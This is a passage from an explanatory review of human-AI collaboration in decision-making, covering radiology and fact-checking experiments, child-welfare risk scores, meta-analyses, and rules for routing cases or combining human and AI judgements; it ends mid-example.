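Using the formula for updating on advice, Agarwal and colleagues estimated that radiologists give a weight of 0.26 to the AI's evidence (b) and 0.88 to their own reading (d). At that value of b, AI evidence that should multiply the odds of disease by 6 multiplies them by only 1.6, an underweighting called automation neglect.

Automation neglect cannot explain why advice did harm. A radiologist who gives her own reading full weight and the AI's too little adjusts her estimate in the right direction, but not far enough. If the advice changes her decision, it changes it to the one an ideal reasoner would make. The researchers attribute the harm to another mistake, which they call *signal dependence neglect*. The AI and the radiologist look at the same film, so her own estimate already reflects part of the AI's evidence. She should consider what the AI's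 answer adds to what she has seen, but the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

In an invented example, 15% of patients have a cloudy area in the lung. A radiologist sees a faint patch and puts the probability at 30%, while the AI puts it at 40%. For someone who knew only the 15% base rate, the AI's estimate would multiply the odds by 3.8. But the radiologist has already seen the patch. Suppose the AI usually gives 50% on films that look like this to her. Its 40% is then weak evidence against a cloudy area and should multiply her odds by, say, 0.8, lowering her estimate to 26%. If she ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and her own and uses the estimated weights, she raises her estimate to 40%.

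This mistake can change the decision. The typical radiologist in the study treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, and so would recommend follow-up above a probability of one in three. In the example, the advice leads the radiologist to recommend a follow-up that neither her own reading nor the combined evidence supports. Teaching radiologists to trust the AI more would make this mistake worse, because if she gave the AI's evidence full weight while still ignoring the overlap, her estimate would rise to 64%.

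Radiologists who saw an AI prediction between 20% and 60% raised their own estimates on average, although an ideal reasoner would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted readings by how the AI's evidence would look to someone who ignored its overlap with the radiologist's own evidence.

| The AI's evidence, if the radiologist ignores the overlap | Share of readings | Change in average error with advice |
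|---|---|---|
| Points the right way and is not too strong | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| Points the right way but is too strong | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Points the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by their shares, the three changes add up to about +0.2 points, which is why the average effect looked like nothing.

### Dividing the films

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out how to assign the films. For each level of the AI's prediction, they estimated the harm from errors under each of the three options, counting a false alarm as half a miss. They added $10 to any option that involved a radiologist and chose the cheapest. Nobody knows the right dollar value for a missed finding, so they repeated the calculation over a wide range of values. The results form a frontier, which shows the lowest harm achievable for each amount of radiologists' time.

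For cloudy areas in the lung, radiologists working alone took 2.8 minutes per patient and caused as much harm as 12.4 missed findings per 100 patients. The least harmful way of dividing cases between radiologists and AI reduced that harm and saved $4.90 of the $10 cost per patient. The gains were similar when compared with radiologists who had AI advice.

If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, and they should decide most of those without the AI. Showing radiologists the AI's prediction helped when the AI was confident that the finding was absent, but the AI alone did even better on those films. When the AI was unsure, radiologists did better without seeing its prediction.

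If radiologists were ideal reasoners, the AI would still read some films alone to save time, 21% of them even if each miss cost $10,000, but a radiologist with AI advice would read the rest. The case for withholding advice therefore depends on reasoning mistakes that training or experience might reduce.

The experiment was too short to test that. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced an AI tool for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, but by the second year only 12%. With practice, radiologists apparently give more weight to the AI's evidence. It is unclear whether they also learn to allow for the overlap, because agreeing with the AI more often doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

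The share of films that should go to the AI is also less certain than the finding that advice failed. When Agarwal and colleagues used the other participants' readings as the standard instead of the Mount Sinai specialists', the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. The pattern of gains and losses from advice held up under the alternative standards, but a hospital that trusted the participants' readings would have less reason to automate. The experiment also used only one academic AI model, and a newer model might justify routing more films to AI.

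No radiologist worked under the proposed allocation. The researchers calculated it from readings made under the four conditions, one finding at a time, but a real film can need checking for several findings. If the AI can safely rule out a cloudy lung but a radiologist still has to check for a broken rib, the hospital saves much less time than the calculation suggests.

### The proposal to separate roles

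Rajpurkar, who worked on the radiology experiment, took its results as a reason to change how hospitals use AI. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," he told RSNA. His editorial with Topol, which appeared in the journal *Radiology* in July 2025, describes three ways to separate the roles:

- In the AI-first model, the AI does the early work, such as gathering the clinical background from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the film.
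- In the doctor-first model, the radiologist starts, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- In the case allocation model, the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

Case allocation is the only one of the three models that is routing, since the other two divide the work on a single case. Neither experiment tested those two. Rajpurkar called case allocation "the most promising approach" in an interview with Radiology Today. In one version, the AI would clear normal films and pass abnormal ones to a radiologist. He and Topol expect hospitals to mix the models. For example, a trauma centre might have the AI go first on night shifts and the doctor go first when teaching residents.

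In a keynote described in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Rajpurkar proposed a more specific rule. The AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's advice only when they were unsure themselves. Showing them advice at that point fits the radiology results poorly, because the AI is unsure about the cases left to clinicians, and advice from an unsure AI made the radiologists worse. The allocation that Agarwal and colleagues calculated mostly withholds advice on films where the AI is unsure.

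The editorial calls for pilot programmes that measure accuracy, workflow and patient outcomes. It also calls for a new system of clinical certification, because the American regulator does not oversee how a tool fits into daily work. Rajpurkar co-founded the company a2z Radiology AI, according to *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider 'division of labor'* in Radiology Business, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

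### Finding the policy from a single curve

Unlike the radiology researchers, the researchers in the fact-checking experiment tested their calculated policies on new participants. Their method starts with the AI's assessment x, its calibrated probability that a statement is true.

An AI deciding alone answers "true" if x is above 50% and "false" if it is below. The probability that it is right is therefore max(x, 1 − x), the larger of the two numbers. V(x) is the probability that a person is right after seeing x. Comparing the two gives the router's rule:

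**refer when V(x) > max(x, 1 − x)**

In the gain formula r × (h − a), V(x) replaces h and max(x, 1 − x) replaces a. An ideal reasoner could always copy the AI, so V(x) would never fall below max(x, 1 − x) and the only reason to automate would be to save time. Automation improves accuracy only where people do worse than they would by copying the AI.

The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, regardless of how it is worded or which AI assessments it averages. A person told "70%" should do equally well whether the AI assessed every such statement at 70% or half of them at 50% and half at 90%. If this holds, measuring one curve, V, which gives people's accuracy at each probability shown, is enough to predict the accuracy of an untested policy. For example, if people learn only that 57% of the statements they receive are true, their predicted accuracy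 is V(57%).

In July 2024, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky used Prolific, a website for paid research studies, to recruit 1,501 people chosen to match the adult population of the United States. Each person judged 30 statements from FEVEROUS, a database of true and false claims written from Wikipedia pages. Of the statements, 65.4% were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. Participants could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance of winning $20 that rose with the accuracy of the probabilities they gave.

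When participants could see the AI's assessment, they were right on 73.5% of statements, while the AI alone would have been right on 73.3%. Although these averages are almost identical, V(x) differs from the AI's accuracy at most points along the curve.

| AI's assessment that the statement is true | AI alone is right | Person who sees the assessment is right | Better judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
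| 50% | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 65% | 65% | 67% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

The two curves cross at 33% and 69%, so the best policy is to automate every statement with an assessment outside that range and refer the rest to people.

The participants fell short of the AI outside that range mainly because they trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Using data from the later stage of the experiment, the researchers estimated that an ideal reasoner in the participants' place would have been right 2.2 percentage points more often. Correcting the participants' overconfidence would have added 1.7 points, while correcting their underweighting of the AI would have added only 0.1. On the scale used for the radiologists, the participants gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.8 and their own 1.6. Both groups gave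 the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, the radiologists because they discounted the AI and the participants mainly because they overrated themselves. The researchers suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may trust the advice but overrate themselves.

### Trying the policies on new people

In September 2024, another 2,000 people each judged eight statements under each of five policies. Under the two policies with routing, they saw only the statements referred to them, and the researchers calculated the AI's accuracy on the rest. The table also includes AI alone for comparison. Human time is an average over all statements, with automated ones counted as zero.

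| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing, with the AI's assessment shown on referred statements | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| Routing, without it | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three signals | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the exact assessment | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
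| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| AI alone | | 73.3% | 0 |

Routing was 2.6 points more accurate than giving people AI advice on every statement, and it took less than half as much human time. It also beat the AI alone by 1.6 points and people alone by about 6, so it achieved complementarity. Both advice policies were slightly less accurate than the AI alone, which is consistent with the average result Vaccaro and colleagues found across many experiments.

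Showing people the AI's assessment on referred statements added only 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Advice helps most when it distinguishes between very different cases. People were right on 73% of statements assessed at 24% and on 79% of those assessed at 81%, but they would have been right on only about 63% if they had known just the average of the two assessments. The referred statements were all assessed between 33% and 69%, where V(x) is fairly flat, so knowing the exact figure helps people little. Without the advice, the best policy automates slightly more, referring only statements assessed between 39% and 68%.

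This supports the radiology calculation, in which most referred films went to radiologists without the AI's prediction. Advice from an unsure AI did harm in radiology but made almost no difference in fact-checking. This may be because radiologists and the AI had the same evidence, the film, whereas participants in the fact-checking experiment could search the web and the AI could not. Those participants' unaided assessments correlated with the AI's at only 0.13 for true statements and 0.20 for false ones.

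The researchers also calculated that the best statistical combination of the AI's assessment and the participants' AI-assisted answers would have been right on 75.3% of statements, compared with 74.9% for routing. A more elaborate way of merging the two judgements would therefore have hardly improved accuracy on this task.

All five predictions came within 1.6 points of the measured accuracy. The least accurate prediction was for people without the AI, who did better than the curve implied. Statements on which the AI is confident are also slightly easier for people, so people's accuracy does not depend only on the probability they see.

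The size of the gain depends on the participants, who were not professional fact-checkers. Without the AI, they were right 68.9% of the time, compared with 65.4% for someone who answered "true" to everything. Professionals would probably do better on the hard statements, which would raise both the share of statements worth referring to people and the gain from referring them. They might also use the AI's advice better, which would reduce routing's advantage over advice. The statements were politically neutral, and the conditions were more artificial than those in the medical screening programmes that have tried routing on real patients. No fact-checking service has adopted the policy based on this test.

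### What happens when the AI improves

GPT-4o was a leading model when the experiment ran, but newer models are far better at this task. In the August 2026 version, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky repeated the calculation on 5,000 of the statements using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the strongest models available in mid-2026, with web access. They needed no new participants because they reused the human curve V(x) from the first stage.

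| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything with AI advice | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Routing, with advice on referred statements | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements referred | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Replacing GPT-4o with the better GPT-5.6 Sol increases routing's lead over AI advice from 1.6 points to 3.7, because people who decide every statement keep overruling an AI that is now usually right. But routing's lead over the AI alone shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.4 before rounding. People had to judge about 20 statements for each additional correct answer with GPT-4o, and about 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

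Most of the statements that GPT-5.6 Sol passes to people are close to 33% or 69%, where people and the AI are almost equally accurate. GPT-4o was often near 50%, where people had their largest advantage.

Even the 0.4 points may be too high, because the researchers measured V(x) on statements that were difficult for GPT-4o. If a much stronger model is still unsure about a statement after a web search, the statement is probably harder for people too, so their accuracy on it would be lower than the old curve predicts.

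Errors in the database add to the uncertainty. The researchers checked 20 statements on which GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the official answer. In 12, the official answer was wrong or ambiguous, and in the other 8 the model was wrong. The model's true accuracy is therefore probably above 86.4%, which leaves fewer errors for people to correct.

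## The case for a person deciding every case with AI advice

With GPT-5.6 Sol as the AI, the fact-checking router would leave 86% of the statements to the model, and no person would look at them. This saves a lot of time, but it is also the main objection to routing. A router has to decide that a case doesn't need a person before any person has seen it, so if the case is unusual in a way the AI cannot detect, nobody will find out.

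A person who decides every case with AI advice has a chance to notice the AI's mistakes. She often has information that the model wasn't given, such as whether a patient has a cough. She may also catch a fault that the developers never thought to test for. Because she sees the full range of cases, she keeps learning what ordinary ones look like and where the AI tends to go wrong.

Faults are a particular problem for routing because they can affect the router as well as the AI. A hospital estimates the AI's accuracy from past films, and that estimate no longer applies if a software update starts to corrupt the images. The fault may even make the AI more confident, and the router would then send fewer films to radiologists when the hospital most needs their review.

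### Broken legs

*Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl's book on whether experts or statistical formulas make better predictions about people, contains the best-known example of a fact that should overrule a formula. A formula puts the probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight at 90%, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because hardly anyone in its data had one. A router that learned from the same data would have the same gap, so it could not learn to refer the professor's case to a person.

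*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) similarly argues that judges may need the power to override a rule if unusual facts or errors in the data make it unreliable. Some of the information algorithms lack may also be morally relevant, and accuracy may not be a court's most important goal.

The standard reply is that people see exceptions like the broken leg far more often than they occur. Meehl himself took this view. In a 1989 review in *Science*, he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula make more wrong changes than right ones. Few of the reasons people have in practice for overruling a formula are as good as a broken leg, which is easy to verify and makes the predicted outcome almost impossible.

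Overriding an AI gets harder to justify as the AI improves, unless the override guards against a much more harmful error, such as a missed cancer. If an AI is right on 90 of 100 cases, overriding it helps on 10 and does harm on 90. A person who overrides 5 of the 10 wrong answers and 5 of the 90 right ones (1 in 18) leaves the number of errors unchanged. To reduce errors, she has to be more than nine times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. If the AI is right on 98 of 100 cases, she has to be more than 49 times as likely.

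Evidence from courts mostly supports the reply too. According to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), people are typically wrong about when to depart from an algorithm, and American judges often override recommendations to release defendants, which raises detention rates. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) describes research in which people blended their own judgement with the algorithm's. They relied on the algorithm too much when their own insight was more valuable, and too little when it was less valuable. A person who spots a broken leg should drop the formula altogether instead of blending the two.

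Some people seem to be good at spotting exceptions. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. These judges may have been better at picking out what mattered from the extra information they had.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

The best evidence that people can correct for an unforeseen fault comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied how the hotline's staff used a risk score introduced there in August 2016. After each call about possible abuse or neglect, the staff decide whether to send an investigator. The score runs from 1 to 20 and summarizes hundreds of items from public records, which the staff can also look up. If the score for a child's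 risk of entering foster care reaches 18, the software labels the case a mandatory investigation, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

The staff took the score seriously. They still investigated about 45% of cases overall, but their investigation rate for cases at the mandatory level rose from 58% to 71%.

The county later discovered that database queries had been returning zeros where the records held real values. Most scores were close to correct, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores staff had seen with the scores the model should have produced.

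When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, staff investigated nearly 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher, against about 30% of the others. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated about the same share whatever score they saw, even one more than 12 points too low. They were worse at catching scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory label and 57% of those labeled by mistake, and at lower scores they hardly distinguished between overestimates and correct scores.

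Because of this fault, a router that automatically closed low-scoring cases would probably have closed some high-risk ones without anyone reading the files.

The staff's corrections matched the score that the model would have given with the right inputs, but this doesn't show that staff were right about the child. The investigations provide some evidence on that. Among the families that staff investigated after seeing a score between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been underestimated, compared with 15% of the rest. But nobody knows what social workers would have found in the families that staff decided not to investigate.

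The staff could also see the correct records and had learned the job before the score existed, advantages that staff elsewhere may lack. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether people who start after the tool arrives would do as well. The staff apparently never noticed the fault, so their corrections protected individual children but didn't get the software repaired.

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar score in a randomized trial with a sample of 4,681. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers met to decide which new reports to investigate. They could consult the score only for a random set of families. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the other families, although the teams investigated the same share of reports in both groups.

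The teams did not investigate more of the high-scoring children, so this gain did not come from following the score mechanically. Their meeting notes suggest that having the family's history in a single number left them freer to discuss information it left out, such as recent changes in the family's circumstances. The score estimates how likely a child is to end up in foster care, whereas the teams had to judge which children an investigation would help.

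Grimon and Mills's trial is probably the strongest recent evidence for keeping a human in the loop, because it measures harm to children instead of agreement with experts. They also estimate that the teams given the algorithm's score did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They could not test this directly, because legal and practical constraints ruled out letting the algorithm decide any cases alone. The trial did not test routing either, so the teams might have done just as well if they had left the clearest cases to the algorithm.

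### Radiologists who came to agree with the AI

The Allegheny data cover only the first 17 months with the score. People who work with an AI for years might learn to use it better, or they might stop checking it.

The lung-clot study by Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis covers a longer period, with up to five years of AI use at eight hospital sites. The AI moved suspicious scans to the top of the queue and marked them with an orange alert, but a radiologist still read and signed every scan. The share of AI-flagged clots that radiologists rejected fell from 30% to 12% and then levelled off. When the AI found no clot, radiologists disagreed in only 2% to 3% of cases throughout.

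Radiologists also handled 16% more scans in total during the AI period than before it, and the average radiologist's monthly number rose from 5.3 to 10.4. The time from a doctor's order to a diagnosis stayed at about 3.6 hours, and patients' death rates after 30 days, 90 days and a year were roughly unchanged.

These results are reassuring, but they come from a before-and-after comparison. The number of radiologists signing reports also fell, from 309 before the AI arrived to 187 afterwards, so the AI may not explain why each of them read more scans. Death rates are also a crude measure of accuracy, because radiologists and the AI disagreed on only about 3% of scans, and changing some of those diagnoses would hardly affect the overall death rate.

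The study has no independent record of which scans showed a clot, so it cannot show whether agreeing with the AI more often made radiologists more accurate. They may have learned from patients' outcomes that the AI was usually right, or they may have developed automation bias. Hospitals may also have encouraged agreement to avoid liability for missed clots.

In an invented example, the AI flags 100 scans, and 85 of them show a clot. Radiologists who accept every flag are right on 85 scans. Those who reject 12 flags are right on 97 if all 12 were false alarms, but on only about 77 if they picked the 12 at random. Radiologists with the same rejection rate could therefore be improving on the AI or making its answers worse.

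Differences between radiologists show the same problem. Those who opened the AI's preview image for about a quarter of its alerts agreed with 91% of its flags. Agreement was only 81% both among those who opened it most often (45% of alerts) and among those who opened it least often (8%). The researchers suggest that the radiologists who rarely opened the image were ignoring the AI, while those who opened it most were checking it closely, but both groups have the same agreement rate. By the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none of the AI's flags, but this could easily be chance, because a radiologist with the median workload would see only about seven flags a year.

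Repeat scans are only weak evidence of whether the radiologist or the AI was right. When patients were scanned again within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting the AI's flag, the AI and the radiologist both found a clot in 31% of the new scans and both found none in 65%. These percentages are based on a few dozen patients at most, and clots can form or dissolve between scans.

### The average result

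Allegheny County and this hospital system are only two cases, and advice may work less well elsewhere. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together usually performed worse than the better of the two alone. In more than 95% of the systems in their data, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are mostly about advice.

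The table shows how much better, on average, the person and AI performed together than whichever of them was better alone. Differences are in standard deviations of performance, and a minus sign means the combination did worse.

| Experiments | Average gap |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| People better than the AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
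| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| Sub-tasks divided in advance | +0.22 |

The last two figures are not significantly different from zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

In one set of experiments, whether people with AI advice outperformed the AI alone depended on who was better to begin with. The interface was the same for each task, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by always following its advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, advice will achieve complementarity on fewer and fewer tasks as models overtake people.

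The meta-analysis does not show that routing would do better. Only 3 of the 106 experiments gave people and the AI separate sub-tasks in advance, and they supplied 4 of the 370 results. Those experiments also split up tasks, whereas routing gives each whole case to either a person or the AI.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated this analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. By October 2026 they had covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure comes from the 171 results, out of 1,955, for which researchers had also tested the AI alone.

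Combinations of people and AI did better in experiments where the two divided the work. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. They also checked only small samples of the agents' work, so some of the underlying data may be wrong.

### Teaching people to use advice

Most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In the typical study, people judged about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and were never told whether they were right.

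When people got feedback on the correct answers, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone by 0.12 standard deviations on average, but they fell short by 0.17 without feedback. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. Explanations may help mainly when people can find out how reliable the AI is.

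This evidence is promising but thin. Only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback, none varied it experimentally, and neither the 0.12 nor the 0.17 is clearly different from zero. Feedback is also scarce in many jobs where it would matter. A lender, for example, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. A hospital could partly solve this by giving radiologists old films for which the correct diagnosis is now known.

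Trials of AI advice rarely measure learning at all. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials and found that only 51 dealt with how users change over time. They divide the effect of advice into two parts:

total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the change when someone first uses the AI, and the *habituation effect* is the further change that comes with repeated use. Advice that does harm at first could become useful later, or the reverse. Wang and Baiocchi propose trials in which people gain and lose access to the AI at different times. Researchers can also measure what Wang and Baiocchi call the *skilling effect* by taking the AI away. This is the difference between people who have just lost the AI and people who never had it.

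Better self-assessment might also help people use advice, since the radiologists whose confidence was closer to their accuracy gained more from the AI. But Martin compared averages, which can miss someone who is overconfident on hard films and underconfident on easy ones, because the two errors cancel out. When Martin grouped answers by confidence and checked each group separately, the association was no longer statistically significant. An association also does not show that training would help.

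If training did correct people's overconfidence, it could improve their decisions substantially. In the fact-checking experiment, the estimated gain from correcting overconfidence was about two-thirds as large as routing's lead over advice.

People can also learn the task itself from an AI. *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at a Chinese teaching hospital, where 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the first, novices who had AI help during training were later more accurate, both with and without it. In the second, using the AI on earlier cases improved novices' later diagnoses without it.

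He and colleagues also review less encouraging research. Students who had used a chatbot for mathematics did worse after losing access to it, and programmers who had used AI to learn a new software library understood the library less well. The declines tended to be concentrated among people who got complete solutions from the AI. He and colleagues argue that an AI can teach people if it lets them see how the features of a case relate to the answer, but hinders their learning if it lets them skip that step.

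In the lung cancer experiments, novices who had AI help during training made more errors in common than those who had it only during diagnosis. Pooling the judgements of novices trained with AI help would therefore correct fewer of their errors.

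## The case for combining independent human and AI judgements

Routing and advice both leave the final decision to either the person or the AI. A combination rule instead derives the decision from several sources of evidence, one of which is the person's judgement. Psychologists call this *mechanical combination*.

The idea comes from the same debate as the broken-leg example. In his 1954 book, Meehl distinguished collecting information about a case from combining it into a prediction. The psychologist Jack Sawyer based his analysis in *Measurement and Prediction, Clinical and Statistical* (1966) on this distinction. An interview is a human way of collecting information and a questionnaire is a mechanical one, and either a person or a formula can combine the results. Sawyer concluded that formulas combined information better than people did, and that they did best when they had human observations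 as well as mechanically collected data. On this view, a clinician contributes most by rating what she sees and leaving the prediction to the formula.

The radiologists who counted the same evidence twice fit this pattern. Their own readings were informative, and the harm came when they merged those readings with the AI's. Collecting the two judgements separately also matters, because a radiologist who has seen the AI's answer partly repeats it in her own.

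### What is lost by choosing one judge

Suppose a patient has one of four equally common illnesses, which can be told apart by whether an X-ray shows a shadow and whether the patient has a fever. The AI has only the X-ray and assumes there is no fever. The doctor knows only whether the patient has a fever and assumes the X-ray is clear.

| Shadow | Fever | Illness | AI's answer | Doctor's answer |
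|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | A | A | A |
| No | Yes | B | A | B |
| Yes | No | C | C | A |
| Yes | Yes | D | C | B |

The best router is right 75% of the time. It sends clear films to the doctor and films with a shadow to the AI. It always gets illness D wrong, because neither the doctor nor the AI ever answers D. A rule that combines their answers is right every time, because the AI answers C only when the film shows a shadow and the doctor answers B only when the patient has a fever. Those two answers together mean D.

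Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, use a similar example in which each judge guesses at random about the missing fact. Each is right half the time and no router can do better, while a model that receives both facts makes no errors. They propose *learning to ask*, in which the system asks the person for information and passes it and the film to a second model, which makes the decision. Routing is the special case in which the second model repeats the person's answer.

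### The log-odds rule

For a yes-or-no question and two judges with independent errors, the correct formula is short:

log odds after combining = log odds from the AI + log odds from the person − log odds of the base rate

Independence here means that among patients who have the disease, knowing the AI's answer does not help predict the person's, and the same is true among patients who do not have it. The formula subtracts the base rate because both estimates already include it and it should count only once.

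If half of all patients have the disease, the base rate has odds of 1 and doesn't affect the result. An AI estimate of 70% is odds of 7 to 3, and a radiologist's estimate of 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Multiplying them gives 28 to 3, or about 90%. Averaging the estimates would give only 75%, even though two separate pieces of evidence point the same way. If only 10% of patients have the disease, the same estimates combine to about 99%, because each judge must have seen strong evidence to give an estimate so far above the base rate.

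A better probability does not always produce a better decision. Suppose the AI is always 70% confident, the radiologist is always 80% confident, and both are calibrated. They agree on 62% of cases, and their shared answer is right 90% of the time. When they disagree, the rule uses the radiologist's answer, which is right in 63% of those cases. Overall, the rule is right 80% of the time, the same as the radiologist alone, because it separates safe cases from doubtful ones but corrects none of her errors. To correct errors, the hospital could ask a second, equally good radiologist to settle the disagreements, as in the confirmation tree. If the second radiologist's errors are independent too, accuracy rises to 86%, with an average of 1.38 human readings per film.

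People are often poor at stating probabilities, but the formula also works if they give only an answer. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, analyse a version that uses how often the person gives each answer in cases where the truth is known. Suppose the AI gives a 40% probability of pneumonia, and the radiologist answers "pneumonia" for 80% of patients who have it and 10% of those who do not. If she answers "pneumonia" this time, the combined probability is 0.4 × 0.8 divided by (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1), or 84%.

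### Errors that people and AI share

Two judges who look at the same X-ray are rarely independent. If a faint rib shadow misleads both, the log-odds rule counts it twice, which is the same mistake the radiologists made. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect, and treats the overlap between what the person and the AI know as central to whether AI assistance helps.

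Nalisnick and colleagues prove that a good AI can make the problem worse. If the AI's probabilities are already perfect for a given film, and the radiologist has no information beyond that film, using this formula to add her answer distorts the probabilities. In a test on photographs that both people and the AI saw, the best-calibrated version of the AI never gave the best combined result. The best-calibrated version did give the best result in another test, where the AI saw pictures of skin lesions and a simulated expert knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's location.

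How much of the gain survives depends on the strength of the correlation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, asked 145 people and five image-recognition networks to sort 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 categories. In their model, each judge has a signal strength, which measures how far its scores for the right category stand above its scores for the wrong ones, relative to the noise. With H for the person's strength, M for the machine's and ρ for the correlation between their scores, the strength R of the best combination is given by:

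R² = (H² + M² − 2ρHM) / (1 − ρ²)

If both judges have a strength of 1, this reduces to R = √(2 / (1 + ρ)). The table uses the correlations that Steyvers and colleagues used in their predictions. These correlations roughly match the ones they measured.

| Pair of equally strong judges | Correlation | Combined strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1.41 |
| Person and AI | 0.33 | 1.23 |
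| Two people | 0.62 | 1.11 |
| Two AI models | 0.71 | 1.08 |
| Identical | 1 | 1.00 |

Adding an equally good AI to a person therefore helps about twice as much as adding another person. The advantage fades when one judge is much stronger than the other. Rearranging the formula gives the improvement over the machine alone:

R² − M² = (H − ρM)² / (1 − ρ²)

The person adds nothing if her strength is exactly ρ times the AI's, where ρ is the correlation between the two. When ρ is 0.33, a person with half the AI's strength raises the combined strength by less than 2%.

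Steyvers and colleagues count a human-AI pair as complementary only if it beats both a pair of people and a pair of AIs, which is a different test from the one used so far. By the formula, at these correlations, a person needs at least 72% of the AI's strength to be a better partner for it than a second AI. Even with no correlation between person and AI, she would need 41%.

The kind of answer people give also matters. On the least distorted photographs, the mixed pairs were right 93.3% of the time when the rule used both judges' confidence and corrected for the mistakes each tended to make, but 89.5% of the time when it used only their labels and made no correction. On the most distorted photographs, the same change lowered accuracy from 74.8% to 63.6%.

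### The no-free-lunch theorem

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that there is no rule for combining the judgements of two well-calibrated judges that any hospital could safely apply without studying the judges first.

Their theorem covers yes-or-no questions and two or more judges, all perfectly calibrated. The rule may use only the probabilities that the judges state, and it must always give the same answer to the same set of probabilities. Peng and colleagues call a rule *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate judge in every possible setting. This is a very low bar, but they prove that every reliable rule follows the same judge every time, unless another judge is completely certain. (If the chosen judge says exactly 50%, the rule may give either answer but has to stick to it.)

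An invented set of 150 films illustrates the problem.

| Films | Disease present | AI's estimate | Radiologist's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | Yes | 90% | 90% |
| 30 | No | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | Yes | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | No | 90% | 20% |
| 10 | No | 20% | 90% |

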